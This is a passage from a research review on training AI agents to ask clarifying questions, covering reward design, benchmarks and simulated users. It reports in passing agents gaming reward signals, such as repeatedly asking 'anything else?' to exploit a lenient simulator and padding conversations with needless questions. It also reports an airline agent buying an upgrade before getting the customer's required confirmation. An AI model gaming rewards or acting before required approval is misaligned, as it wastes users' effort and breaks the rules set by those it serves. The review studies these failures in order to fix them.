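An agent can ask a sensible question and still fail to use the answer. In another of Liu and Yang's scenes, a version of the robot that could only confirm its own guesses asked, "Do you mean the object on the right with a colorful pattern?" When the person replied that they wanted the digestive tablets, the robot repeated the question because it was waiting for a yes or no.

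In *LHAW*, the language model judge found that agents failed to use a correct answer in 7% to 15% of runs with questions, and misunderstood an answer in 8% to 30%. These errors may help explain why asking restored only part of the lost performance. On one group of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every task when the instructions were complete. When information was missing, it did so on 47% of tasks if it couldn't ask questions and 78% if it could. Many agents also asked about the wrong thing, as in PersonaCUABench.

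The agent also has to get the answer before it acts. Deng and colleagues describe an airline customer who wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the total cost. The price turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's rule to get the customer's confirmation first.

How late an agent can usefully ask a question depends on what information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that information about the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through a long task. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, remained valuable until about halfway. After that, asking about anything led to worse results than never asking.

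An agent can forget an answer even when it arrives in time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a 2026 study of failures in long tasks, describes agents that forget earlier clarifications and instructions such as "never modify production". According to the study, this can happen because the agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, or because newer information interferes with older information. The agent may then return to the assumption that the answer had corrected.

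### People check less after answering questions

Clarifying questions also affect how carefully people check the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated at the start. For example, one recommended lock could be installed by the user, as they preferred, but would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it within one.

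People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations without changes, while the other group accepted 39%. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because their recommendations reflected the preferences they had just given, while the other group got options chosen at random. People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations, 76% compared with 61%.

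But people were more likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision they had answered a question about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake there, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere, and pointed out the mistake less often (23% compared with 37%). After telling the assistant that they wanted to install the lock themselves, they may have assumed that it had handled the rest of the installation correctly. An agent that asks before acting therefore can't count on the person to catch its remaining mistakes.

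## Why rewarding only task completion discourages useful questions

Many agents ask too few questions or ask about the wrong things, and some researchers blame the rewards used in training. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe that most work on language model agents aims only at task success, and conclude that this harms agents' ability to interact with users. There is a good argument that rewarding only completion discourages questions when most training tasks are fully specified. But experiments show that on unclear tasks, the same rewards can also lead agents to ask too many questions, many of them useless.

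### When nothing is missing

Suppose the architect types "put a red block on the yellow tower" and the builder can see the yellow tower. No answer could raise the builder's score, so a question only takes up time. If asking takes two extra steps, discounting might lower the final reward from 0.86 to 0.84. Reinforcement learning will gradually make questions rarer, because episodes without them earn slightly more.

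This pressure arises because taking longer can reduce the builder's reward. With no discount, no penalty per step and no limit on the number of steps, a builder that asked a needless question would earn as much as one that didn't, so training would not discourage the question.

### When a few tasks are unclear

Suppose that 13% of the training tasks are unclear, about the same share as in the IGLU data, and that asking a question on these tasks raises the expected score by 0.5, as it would if the builder otherwise had to guess between two equally likely towers. Every question carries a penalty of 0.1.

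An agent that always asks gains 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065 per task on average but incurs a penalty of 0.1 for asking, so it has a net loss of 0.035. An agent that asks only when the task is unclear has an average net gain of 0.13 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.052. The best policy under this reward therefore asks questions when the task is unclear, as in an assistance game.

The difficulty is that the agent has to learn which tasks are unclear. Let *h* be the share of unclear tasks on which it asks, and *f* the share of clear tasks on which it asks. Its average gain from asking is:

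0.13 × 0.4 × *h* − 0.87 × 0.1 × *f* = 0.052*h* − 0.087*f*

An agent that can't tell the two kinds of task apart asks equally often on both, so *h* = *f* and asking less always improves its reward. Training may therefore remove most questions before the agent learns when they help, leaving it few examples to learn from. The house-building assistant trained with PPO largely gave up building for a similar reason.

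An agent can benefit from asking questions even if it isn't very good at spotting unclear tasks. For the example program that would score 0.75 on the IGLU test set, *h* is 0.56 and *f* is 0.06. With the numbers above, an agent that relied on this program would gain about 0.024 per task.

The mix of tasks also matters. If more than 20% of the tasks were unclear, always asking would beat never asking.

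### Finding a useful question and giving it credit

Some tasks require several questions before the agent can succeed. If an untrained agent needs three particular questions and has a 5% chance of choosing each one correctly, it will get all three right in about one of 8,000 attempts. When the reward depends only on completing the task, an attempt with two of the right questions gets the same reward as an attempt with none, so the agent can't learn that those two were good.

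Many developers now use a training method called GRPO, in which the agent makes several attempts at the same task. Training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every attempt at a task fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. The agent also learns nothing about asking questions when none of its attempts includes one. With five attempts per task and a 1% chance of asking in each, only about 5% of tasks have at least one attempt that includes a question.

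Success after a question can also be misleading because, as *CLEAT* points out, the agent might have done just as well without asking. Suppose a traveller has to arrive by a certain time, and the agent must choose between two flights with the same airline. It asks which airline the traveller prefers, learns nothing useful and then happens to pick the right flight. Basic GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same credit, so it strengthens the useless question along with the choice of flight. If the agent had asked about the arrival time but then made a booking mistake, training would have weakened a good question.

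These errors tend to average out, but only over many attempts, which makes learning slow. A more direct test starts from the same point in the conversation, with the same hidden goal, and compares the outcomes when the agent asks and when it proceeds without asking.

The benefit of asking also depends on how well the agent uses the answers. An agent that ignores them gains nothing from a good question, so training may discourage questions that would have become useful once the agent learned to use the answers.

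### ASK-TO-ACT: fetching the right cup

Ramrakhya and colleagues compared several rewards on their cup task, which they call ASK-TO-ACT. The simulated robot must explore the house, work out which cup the user wants and put it on the coffee table. The cups may differ in colour, location, size or a combination of these, and identifying the right one takes one to four questions.

At each step, the robot chooses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the sink or picking up an apple, or asks a yes-or-no question. It can ask whether the user wants a particular object ("Is it the red cup?"), or whether the object is on a particular piece of furniture or is a particular size. A language model that knew the target worked out the answers and the useful sequences of questions before training began, because running it during training would have been too slow. The robot's policy is a vision-language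 model with 0.5 billion parameters.

The full reward at each step is:

reward = 10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + *u* − 0.05 × surplus question − 0.01

"Success" is 1 when the robot finishes the task, and "subgoal" is 1 when it completes part of the task, such as picking up the right cup. If the task needs *K* questions, *u* is 1/*K* for each question that helps to identify the cup, up to a total of 1. "Surplus question" is 1 for each question beyond the budget, which is normally *K*. The robot also loses 0.01 at every step.

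The researchers compared this with two simpler rewards that included nothing for questions. The success-only reward gave the robot 10 for finishing and subtracted 0.01 per step. The subgoal reward gave the robot credit for going to the right object, picking it up, going to the right piece of furniture and putting the object down.

The table includes two other comparisons. In one, the researchers trained the robot with the full reward but didn't let it ask questions. In the other, a program picked a matching object at random and delivered it using a perfect planner. The harder tasks needed more questions than the training tasks.

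| Method | Success in new scenes | Questions asked, relative to number needed | Success on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only reward | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Subgoal reward | 34.9% | 3.8 | 16.5% |
| Full reward, unable to ask | 33.7% | 0 | 22.4% |
| Random choice, perfect delivery | 37.3% | – | 23.7% |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% |

The robot rewarded only for success never succeeded, so it had not learned to fetch anything. If it had merely stopped asking questions, it could still have guessed the right object about a third of the time. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that completion rewards remove questions.

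The reward lost by asking can't explain this result either. Every task was unclear, and if there were two possible cups, an answer would raise the expected reward from about 5 to 10. An extra step reduced the reward by at most about 0.11, including the effect of the 0.99 discount factor. Asking was clearly worthwhile, but the robot received no reward until it had completed a long series of actions. A robot that chose among the 116 skills at random would get a particular series of four right about once in 181 million tries. The real policy started from a trained model and could recover from wrong moves, so its chances were better, but it still learned nothing useful.

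The robot trained on subgoals, by contrast, asked almost four times as many questions as it needed, yet did no better than guessing. Ramrakhya and colleagues explain that the subgoal reward encourages good questions only indirectly, when they lead the robot to pick up the right object. The robot evidently did not learn which questions to ask or how to use the answers.

The robot succeeded far more often with the full reward, and the gain depended on asking questions, since the same reward without questions led to only 33.7% success. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus for useful questions, because the full reward also had a question budget and used a language model's list of subgoals, which could include searching for all the cups.

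Even this robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. The penalty for a surplus question was only 0.05, compared with a reward of 10 for success. When the researchers let the robot ask up to four extra questions without a penalty, its success rate rose further, but it also asked more questions.

Exploring the house was part of the difficulty. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, succeeded in 96.2% of new scenes when it had worked examples and a complete written description of the house, but in only 61.8% when it had to find the objects itself.

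Ramrakhya and colleagues also score robots with a formula that combines success with the number of questions, but some of the reported scores are hard to reconcile with it. For example, a robot that never asks can score at most half its success rate, which would be 16.9% in new scenes, but its reported score is 25.7%. The success rates and question counts are safer to compare.

### PPP: finishing the task and sparing the user

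Sun and colleagues studied agents that search program code or collections of documents. They had a language model turn complete task descriptions into vague ones, which shortened the software descriptions from an average of 194 words to 11. One research task became "Which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal?"

A user simulator with the full description answered the agent's questions. It also had one of 20 preferences about how the agent should ask them, such as one at a time or only as multiple choice.

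The researchers' training method, PPP, adds two rewards to the one for completing the task:

- **Interaction:** The agent gains 0.05 if the original description contains the answers to all its questions. It loses 0.1 for each question the simulator can't or won't answer, and 0.5 for each one that requires information beyond the description, such as further reading.
- **Preferences:** The agent gains 0.05 for following the user's preference and usually loses reward for violating it.

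The total reward is limited to between 0 and 1, so poor questions don't lower the reward for a run that would have earned 0 anyway.

The table shows the results for finding which functions in a program need changing, all with vague requests. Each score is out of 100.

| Training reward | Task | Interaction | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
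| Task and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
| Task and interaction | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |

Training with only the task reward improved the task score as much as the full reward did, but it left the interaction score roughly unchanged and made the agent worse at following preferences. On the document task, it raised the interaction score from 37.60 to 39.60 and lowered the preference score from 64.76 to 48.21. The full reward raised all three scores on both tasks.

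A session passes on the interaction score only if it puts little burden on the user. A wrong answer given without asking counts as a heavy burden, so getting more tasks right can raise the score even if the agent's questions don't improve. A flat score may therefore hide worse questions. The preference score includes only sessions in which the agent asked something, so it may cover different sessions for different agents.

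In Sun and colleagues' preliminary experiments, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session without the interaction penalties or bonus, and 51% of them were good. With only the penalties, it asked 0.81 per session, and 90% were good. With both the penalties and the bonus, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good.

Leaving out the penalties therefore led to more questions, including more good ones, but users also got about 2.3 poor questions per session instead of 0.1. This fits the arithmetic above, since 12 of every 13 training requests were vague and the task reward did not penalize questions, so the agent risked little by asking.

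An agent trained to finish tasks also has no particular reason to keep habits that only the user cares about. One simulated user wanted questions in JSON, a format for structured data. Without the preference reward, the agent's score for asking in JSON fell from 1.00 to 0.30 during training.

Before training, the model did no better on vague requests when it could ask questions than when it couldn't. It improved only after training with the full reward. All the scores above come from simulated users, though Sun and colleagues also ran a study with people.

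### When raters see only one reply

Rewards learned from people's judgements can also discourage clarifying questions. Raters usually compare a chatbot's possible next replies without seeing how the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads raters to prefer complete but presumptuous answers. A question about which sport a user means by "football" looks less complete than an answer that assumes one, because the rater never sees the better answer that might follow the question.

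They propose judging a question by its result instead. A simulated user answers the question, the model gives its final answer, and the question ranks highly if that answer is the one the user wanted. Suppose two of three users mean one thing by a query and the third means another. A direct answer can satisfy two of them, but asking which meaning the user intends could satisfy all three. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer ranks higher, which discourages needless questions.

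The researchers tested this on factual queries with three language models. When every model had to ask a question, training on the results of questions led to better final answers than training with a reward model that had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The F1 scores were 32.8 versus 28.3 for Llama 2, 36.5 versus 30.9 for Llama 3, and 33.9 versus 29.5 for Gemma. This suggests that ratings of single replies are poor at identifying useful questions. The experiment does not test whether raters prefer direct answers over questions, because all the options were questions.

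Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. After training on results, Llama 2 asked a question on 56% of queries, up from 12%. The share rose from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma, and all three models' final answers improved.

This is a case where rewarding only outcomes did not discourage questions. The training rewarded only the final answer, with no separate credit for asking. But about 60% of the test queries were ambiguous, and the score took the user's reply into account.

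Researchers can also tell raters to value questions, as DeepMind did in the playroom.

### When most queries are clear

In their work on clarifying incomplete queries, Li and colleagues ran a test closer to the example with 13% unclear tasks. Of their questions about financial tables, 16% were ambiguous. In one, the "operating loss carryforward amount" could have referred to either of two years. After learning from example conversations, a model with 7 billion parameters still never asked a question. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o simulating the user.

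| Reward | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer, informative questions and correct decision to ask | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The model asked no questions before training, and rewarding only the final answer increased them slightly, but it still missed more than 90% of the ambiguous queries. More questions would probably have earned it a higher reward, since the model that asked more also gave better answers. The training did not penalize properly formed questions, so the model probably asked so few because it had not tried enough of them to learn their value. Each result comes from a single training run.

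The full reward made the model ask too often instead. In 100 queries with the same mix, it would ask on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its questions would be unnecessary.

A model that learns to ask better questions may still stop asking too soon. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that training greatly improved results when models had to ask a fixed number of questions, set by how many details were missing. When the trained models could choose how many to ask, they asked fewer. With patient simulated users, the average number of answered questions fell by 1.86 for a model trained with patient users and by 4.78 for one trained with impatient users.

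### InteractComp: models that answer too soon

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested already trained models on 210 search questions that can't be answered reliably without asking for more information. Each question describes a little-known target using only features that it shares with something more famous. The agent isn't given the details that distinguish the two. It can search the web, answer, or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user that has those details.

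GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 17 models, at 13.73%. Its accuracy rose to 67.88% when it received the hidden details at the start, so missing information was its main problem. Its accuracy also rose, to 25.24%, when it could ask questions but not search. In another test, requiring it to ask at least eight questions raised its accuracy from 20% to 40%.

The same requirement helped Claude Sonnet 4 only modestly. Asking often also didn't guarantee success, as GPT-4o-mini asked a question in 74% of its turns but answered only 7% of the queries correctly. In PersonaCUABench, requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask questions didn't help.

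Deng and colleagues also compared models released over 15 months. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of complete search questions, rose from about 10% to 70%, while accuracy on InteractComp stayed between about 6% and 14%, so the models evidently got better at searching without getting better at asking questions.

These results are consistent with the argument against completion-only rewards but do not test it, because the researchers did not vary how the models were trained. They also revised any question that at least two of three models, including GPT-5, could answer without asking for clarification, so the low scores without clarification are partly due to the design. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

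Deng and colleagues suggest training agents on InteractComp and rewarding correct answers. This would still reward only task completion, but on tasks where the agent would usually have to ask a question before it could earn the reward.

### The claim that the evidence supports

Rewarding only task completion discourages questions when most training tasks are fully specified and asking has a downside for the agent. When most tasks are unclear, the same reward can encourage questions, but it doesn't reliably teach the agent which ones are useful. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid bothering the user, apart from any time lost by asking.

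The experiments support the second part of this claim better than the first. Agents trained on outcomes alone rarely asked questions when 16% of queries were ambiguous, often asked when about 60% were, and asked too many when nearly all the tasks were unclear. But the studies used different models, tasks and costs, so the share of ambiguous tasks may not explain this pattern.

None of these experiments shows a completion-only reward causing an agent that already asks useful questions to stop asking them. Researchers could test this by training copies of such an agent with the same reward and time penalty but different shares of unclear tasks, then measuring how often each copy asks questions on new unclear tasks. If the argument is right, the copies trained mostly on fully specified tasks should ask less often, even when a question would help.

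## Training agents to ask useful questions

An agent learns little from an outcome reward if it rarely asks good questions. Most training methods therefore add other guidance, such as example dialogues or a score for each question.

### Copying good dialogues

The simplest approach is to train a model to reproduce conversations in which an agent asks good questions. At each step, training reduces:

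loss = −log *P*(demonstrated action | conversation so far)

An agent can learn by imitating demonstrations, in which each action may be a question, a reply or a command to a booking system. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write about 25,000 conversations based on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking trains, hotels and restaurants. The new versions contained ambiguities that the agent could resolve only by asking. Training a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate them raised the share of tasks it completed with a simulated user only from 25.6% to 28.8%. The researchers suggest that the model learned the form of the dialogues but not when or why to ask.

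Another method, STaR-GATE, has the agent attempt many tasks and then trains it on its most successful attempts. Patel and colleagues tried this on their breakfast tasks, keeping the top third of attempts, ranked by how many preferences they satisfied. With new users, the trained agent satisfied 33.5% of preferences, no better than the 34.3% it managed without training, and it still asked only about two questions per task. Training probably didn't help because even the agent's best attempts contained few useful questions.

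### Learning from a teacher that knows the goal

Patel and colleagues' method, Reflection-DPO, uses a teacher language model that has the user's preferences in its prompt. The teacher never needs to ask anything, so a student that copies it learns to act without asking, even though the student doesn't have those preferences. In the researchers' test, a student trained to copy the teacher satisfied only 16.5% of new users' preferences, while an untrained agent that never asked satisfied 28.6%.

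Reflection-DPO therefore turns some of the teacher's actions into questions:

1. The student attempts a task, and the teacher chooses the action it would take at each step.
2. Where the two differ, the student sees both actions and writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the question might be about toppings.
3. If the student already gave the teacher's action a higher probability than its own, that action becomes the preferred one. Otherwise, a program measures how much the question helps:

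   usefulness = *P*(teacher's action | conversation, question) − *P*(teacher's action | conversation)

4. If the usefulness is above a threshold, the question becomes the preferred action. If it isn't, the teacher's action does, unless the student considered that action very unlikely. The program then discards the step.
5. The student trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred action more likely relative to what the student originally did.

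The researchers got about 5,000 training examples from 192 attempts, and 37% of the examples were questions. Training raised the share of new users' preferences the agent satisfied from 34.3% to 42.9%, and the number of questions it asked per task from 2.3 to 9.5. The agent asked more questions when more preferences applied, but it still asked four or five more than there were preferences to discover.

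The comparison with the rejected action seems to be important. When Patel and colleagues had the student copy only the preferred actions, it satisfied 34.9% of preferences and asked 2.9 questions. Acikgoz and colleagues found a similar gap. They used DPO on pairs of booking conversations with the same user goal, where the agent asked and succeeded in one but didn't ask and failed in the other. The model then completed 45.7% of its tasks, compared with 28.8% when it learned by copying.

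### Rewarding the question itself

With reinforcement learning, the agent writes its own questions and receives a score for them. In SpeakRL, a language model judges whether each question is relevant, clear, specific and likely to move the task forward. The reward is:

reward = correct format + judged quality of the question

This reward doesn't depend on completing the booking, but the share of completed tasks still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The result is no better than DPO's, given the margin of error. The researchers used the same part of MultiWOZ for training and testing, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of request.

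A more structured approach is to give the judge a checklist. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench from exam-style questions with known answers. A language model removes details from each question and lists what it removed. Another model plays the user, reveals a detail only if the agent asks for it, and scores each turn:

| Turn | What the agent does | Reward |
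|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of the missing details | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Training on this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. The model obtained every missing detail before giving 67.9% of its answers, up from 21.4%. The same judge supplied the rewards and graded the test, which may have inflated the second figure in particular.

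### Rewarding what the answer reveals

A question can look sensible and still produce a useless answer. Li and colleagues therefore score the effect of the answer. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen model, meaning one that does not change during training, to estimate how likely the correct final answer is with and without the user's reply:

information reward = 0.3 × [log *P*(correct answer | conversation with reply) − log *P*(correct answer | conversation without reply)]

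If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a figure that a financial table gives for two years. The question "Which period are you asking about?" gets the user to name the year, while "Could you provide more context?" only gets the user to repeat the request, so the second question should earn almost nothing.

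An agent that never asks can't learn from this reward, because there is no reply to score. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 if the agent asks about an ambiguous query. It subtracts 0.3 if the agent fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one.

Li and colleagues tested the method on questions about financial tables, where a reward for the final answer alone had left the model asking on only 8.7% of ambiguous queries. They then removed one part of the full reward at a time:

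| Reward | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| No information reward | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| No reward or penalty for the decision to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |

The reward for deciding to ask accounted for most of the increase in questions. The information reward mainly made the questions more useful to the agent. In conversations where the agent asked something, the answer score was 0.768 with the information reward and 0.700 without it.

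Freezing the scoring model also helped. When the agent being trained scored its own questions, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries and its answer score fell to 0.607. The researchers attribute this to the reward for the same question shifting as the agent changes.

CIGAsk requires the correct answer to each query and a label for whether the query is ambiguous. Tasks such as booking trips or editing files often have many acceptable outcomes, and few datasets label which requests are ambiguous.

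### Rewarding the whole conversation

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps outcome rewards but changes how they are added up over a conversation. It trains agents in eight environments with simulated users. In one, the agent books travel for a user with unstated preferences, and in another it guesses what the user is thinking of. The agent earns a reward when it makes measurable progress, and most questions earn nothing directly.

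Training collapsed when each turn received only its own reward. A question in the guessing game narrows the possibilities but receives a reward of 0, which is below average whenever any attempt at the task has received a positive reward. Training then makes the question less likely, even though the correct guess depended on it.

The best version gave every turn in a conversation the same credit, based on a discounted total:

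score = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward on the first turn, and γ is the discount factor. A question delays later rewards, so asking one raises the score only if it leads to enough further progress. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 across the eight environments with this score and 0.508 with a plain sum.

The training encouraged longer productive conversations. On average, a 4-billion-parameter model received its last reward on turn 2.3 before training and turn 6.1 afterwards. Its score for booking travel rose from 0.141 to 0.509. But its score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81 in an environment that specifically tests clarifying questions, which the researchers had kept out of training. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from using the booking and search tools better.

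Qian and colleagues first trained the agents to copy conversations by GPT-4o, which more than doubled the final score in some environments. Without this stage, progress levelled off early. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the UserRL method to different models without this stage. The conversations got shorter from the start of training, and the agents often acted before they had enough information.

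Part of the problem is that outcome rewards are often uninformative early on. In customer-service tasks, Kong and colleagues found that 76% of the groups of attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model all ended with the same result, so GRPO had nothing to compare. Their method, InfoPO, adds a reward for replies that change what the agent does next:

information reward = average log *P*(next action | reply) − average log *P*(next action | no reply)

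The averages are over the tokens of the agent's actual next action. Unlike CIGAsk, this method doesn't require a known correct answer. A gate gives the information reward more weight when a group's outcomes are alike than when they differ.

Across 13 measures, the model averaged 0.455 with InfoPO, 0.395 with the UserRL method and 0.267 without training. With the information reward alone, it averaged only 0.312. Evidently, an agent can learn to gather information that changes its actions but still not learn which actions finish the task.

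### One task, several training methods

The studies so far used different tasks and users, so their scores don't show which method is best. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) compared several methods on the same task using the same 7-billion-parameter model.

The agent plays a shop assistant. A customer refers to an item, for example by asking "How highly rated is that one?", and the agent sees a list of the items the customer could mean. It can ask about one attribute at a time, such as brand, price or position, or name an item and end the episode. A scripted customer always replies accurately. The reward is:

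reward = 1 if the item is right, or −1 if it is wrong, − 0.1 × number of questions

The agent can ask up to three questions. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 require none. For the rest, a program with access to the correct item calculates how many questions each episode requires.

The untrained model asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that needed none and did not ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its average reward was 0.486, lower than the 0.584 it earned when told to always answer immediately. Most of its questions did not seek clarification. In a separate set of episodes, 234 of the 368 opening replies that counted as questions were offers, such as to add something to the customer's cart, and only six asked which item the customer meant. This is partly because the prompt told the model to respond to the customer but not that it had to identify an item.

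The researchers then trained the model in four ways:

- **Supervised training** copied the program that knows the right item. It used 11,035 real episodes and 18,600 artificial ones, most of which needed two or three questions.
- **GRPO** started from the supervised model and compared four attempts at each real episode.
- **ArCHer** also started from the supervised model, and trained a second network to estimate how much reward would follow each question or answer.
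- **BACE**, the researchers' own method, froze the supervised model and had it write one possible question and one possible answer at each turn. Reinforcement learning trained only a small chooser that picked between them, with the help of a running list of the items still possible.

The table shows how often each version named the right item after exactly the number of questions needed. The last group includes a few episodes that three questions can't resolve.

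| Method | One question | Two questions | Three or more | Average reward, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.4% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.486 |
| Supervised | 97.6% | 85.9% | 47.9% | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 99.0% | 66.0% | 25.0% | 0.926 |
| ArCHer | 98.3% | 62.3% | 20.0% | 0.918 |
| BACE | 97.8% | 85.3% | 56.2% | 0.940 |

All four trained versions asked questions in almost every ambiguous episode and in none of the clear ones. Telling the two apart was easy because a clear episode listed only one item. Knowing when to stop asking was harder, and training the supervised model further with GRPO or ArCHer made it worse at this. The resulting models usually gave their answer when they still needed to ask one more question.

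An outcome reward can therefore make an agent stop asking useful questions that it already asks, at least when each question carries a small penalty. Even with the penalty, the missing questions would have earned more reward on average. Suppose two items remain after the first question. Guessing earns 0.9 if correct and −1.1 if wrong, an average of −0.1, while asking a second question reliably earns 0.8. But a correct guess earns more than asking, so GRPO strengthens it more whenever both appear in the same group. Wrong guesses should correct this over time, but only about 9% of the real training episodes needed more than one question, which may have been too few.

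One of the five GRPO runs stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes, and it accounts for most of the drop on two-question episodes. But every run ended below the supervised model on episodes that needed three or more questions.

BACE learned from the same reward without losing these questions, so the reward was adequate. BACE estimated the value of asking and of answering separately at each turn, and it had access to the list of remaining items. In over 99% of its decisions, it followed the rule of asking while more than one item was possible. A programmer could have written that rule by hand, and BACE took about five times as much computing time as GRPO to learn it. The method would be more useful in a task where some remaining differences don't matter.

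These results suggest that an outcome reward is enough when an agent can already ask questions and one answer gives it the information it needs. When success depends on a series of questions, the agent needs credit for each step or many more examples. More examples helped the supervised model. With 150 training episodes, it already asked a first question at the right times, but it found the right item in only 33% of episodes that needed several questions. That rose to 71% with all the real episodes and 88% with the artificial ones.

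### Collecting the reward without asking well

Rewarding questions can encourage an agent to ask when it has nothing left to find out. Taken literally, the AskBench reward table gives an agent 1.0 for repeating a question that covers every missing detail and −2.0 for answering before the last turn. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of their model to correct false claims in users' questions. After training, it asked at least one unnecessary question in 46.3% of conversations involving such claims, up from 0.8% before.

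The checklist method also has no reward for answering a clear request directly. On a separate set of clear tasks, the untrained model always responded without asking, while the two trained versions did so 62.5% and 50% of the time. All the reported rates are multiples of one eighth, so the set probably had very few tasks.

Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that SpeakRL has no penalty for unnecessary questions and that an agent could exploit this. Its format score also favours asking, since an agent must ask a question to earn the full point. The shorter conversations in their test suggest that the agent did not prolong them, but every training dialogue contained something to clarify.

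The most direct way to discourage unnecessary questions is to penalize the agent for asking about clear requests, as CIGAsk does. The size of the penalty is hard to get right. Li and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the reward and penalty together, and the answer score was highest at 0.3. The effect also depends on the model. With the same settings, a Qwen model asked questions about 26.0% of clear queries, while a Gemma model did so for 3.1%.

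*Asking What Matters* instead combines four equally weighted scores. They measure whether the agent's questions avoid what the task already states, differ from one another, have answers the user can give, and matter to the task. An agent that rewords one answerable question several times would score well on answerability but lose points for repetition.

Another shortcut is to ask a question that the simulator will always answer. The clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained for customer service learned to ask whether there was anything else, and did so until they made the simulated customer stricter. CIGAsk's simulated user is similarly strict. It gives only the detail the agent asks about, and responds to a vague question by asking the agent to be specific.

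Kong and colleagues checked whether their information reward had the same weakness. Of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were questions about a specific missing detail and 12.4% were general open questions. When they removed the gate, general questions became much more common and the conversations grew longer. The gate therefore helps prevent this shortcut, probably because it reduces the information reward once the outcomes give the agent something to learn from.

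Some questions fail because the agent never lets the user answer. When trained without CIGAsk's reward for the decision to ask, the agent was about twice as likely to produce a faulty question. Often it wrote a plausible answer to its own question or restated the query as a fact. CIGAsk also subtracts 0.3 from the reward for malformed questions.

An agent can also learn to ask as many questions as the training allows instead of as many as it needs. This is a particular risk with AskBench, where conversations have a fixed number of turns. Zhao and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which the agent had to ask on the first turn and answer on the second. On questions with false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered immediately in 387 of 400 cases and scored 1.0%, although it had corrected all the false claims in 73.5% of its answers. Its score therefore reflects how well it followed the format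 more than whether it knew when to ask.

A test can reveal the shortcut of always asking one question by varying how many questions each episode needs. When Khebour and Krishnaswamy told the untrained model to ask exactly once and then answer, it found the right item in 78.2% of the episodes that needed one question but only 37.0% of those that needed two. It also asked a question in all 1,701 episodes that needed none.

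## Simulated users and real people

Most methods for teaching agents to ask questions rely on user simulators, because training takes far more conversations than people could supply. A single training run in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* could include up to 76,800 conversations. But an agent that does well with a simulator may do worse with people, who forget details, misread questions and lose patience. The crowd workers who tried the IGLU builders on Greenlands could not test this, because those builders could not ask questions. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 replaced the simulator with people.

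### How a simulator answers

The language model that plays the user usually has both the hidden goal and rules for answering in its prompt. In the two-tower example, the goal might be a red block on the yellow tower. The rules might be to answer only what the builder asks, and to say so if the goal doesn't contain the answer. If the builder asks "Which tower?", the model replies "the yellow one".

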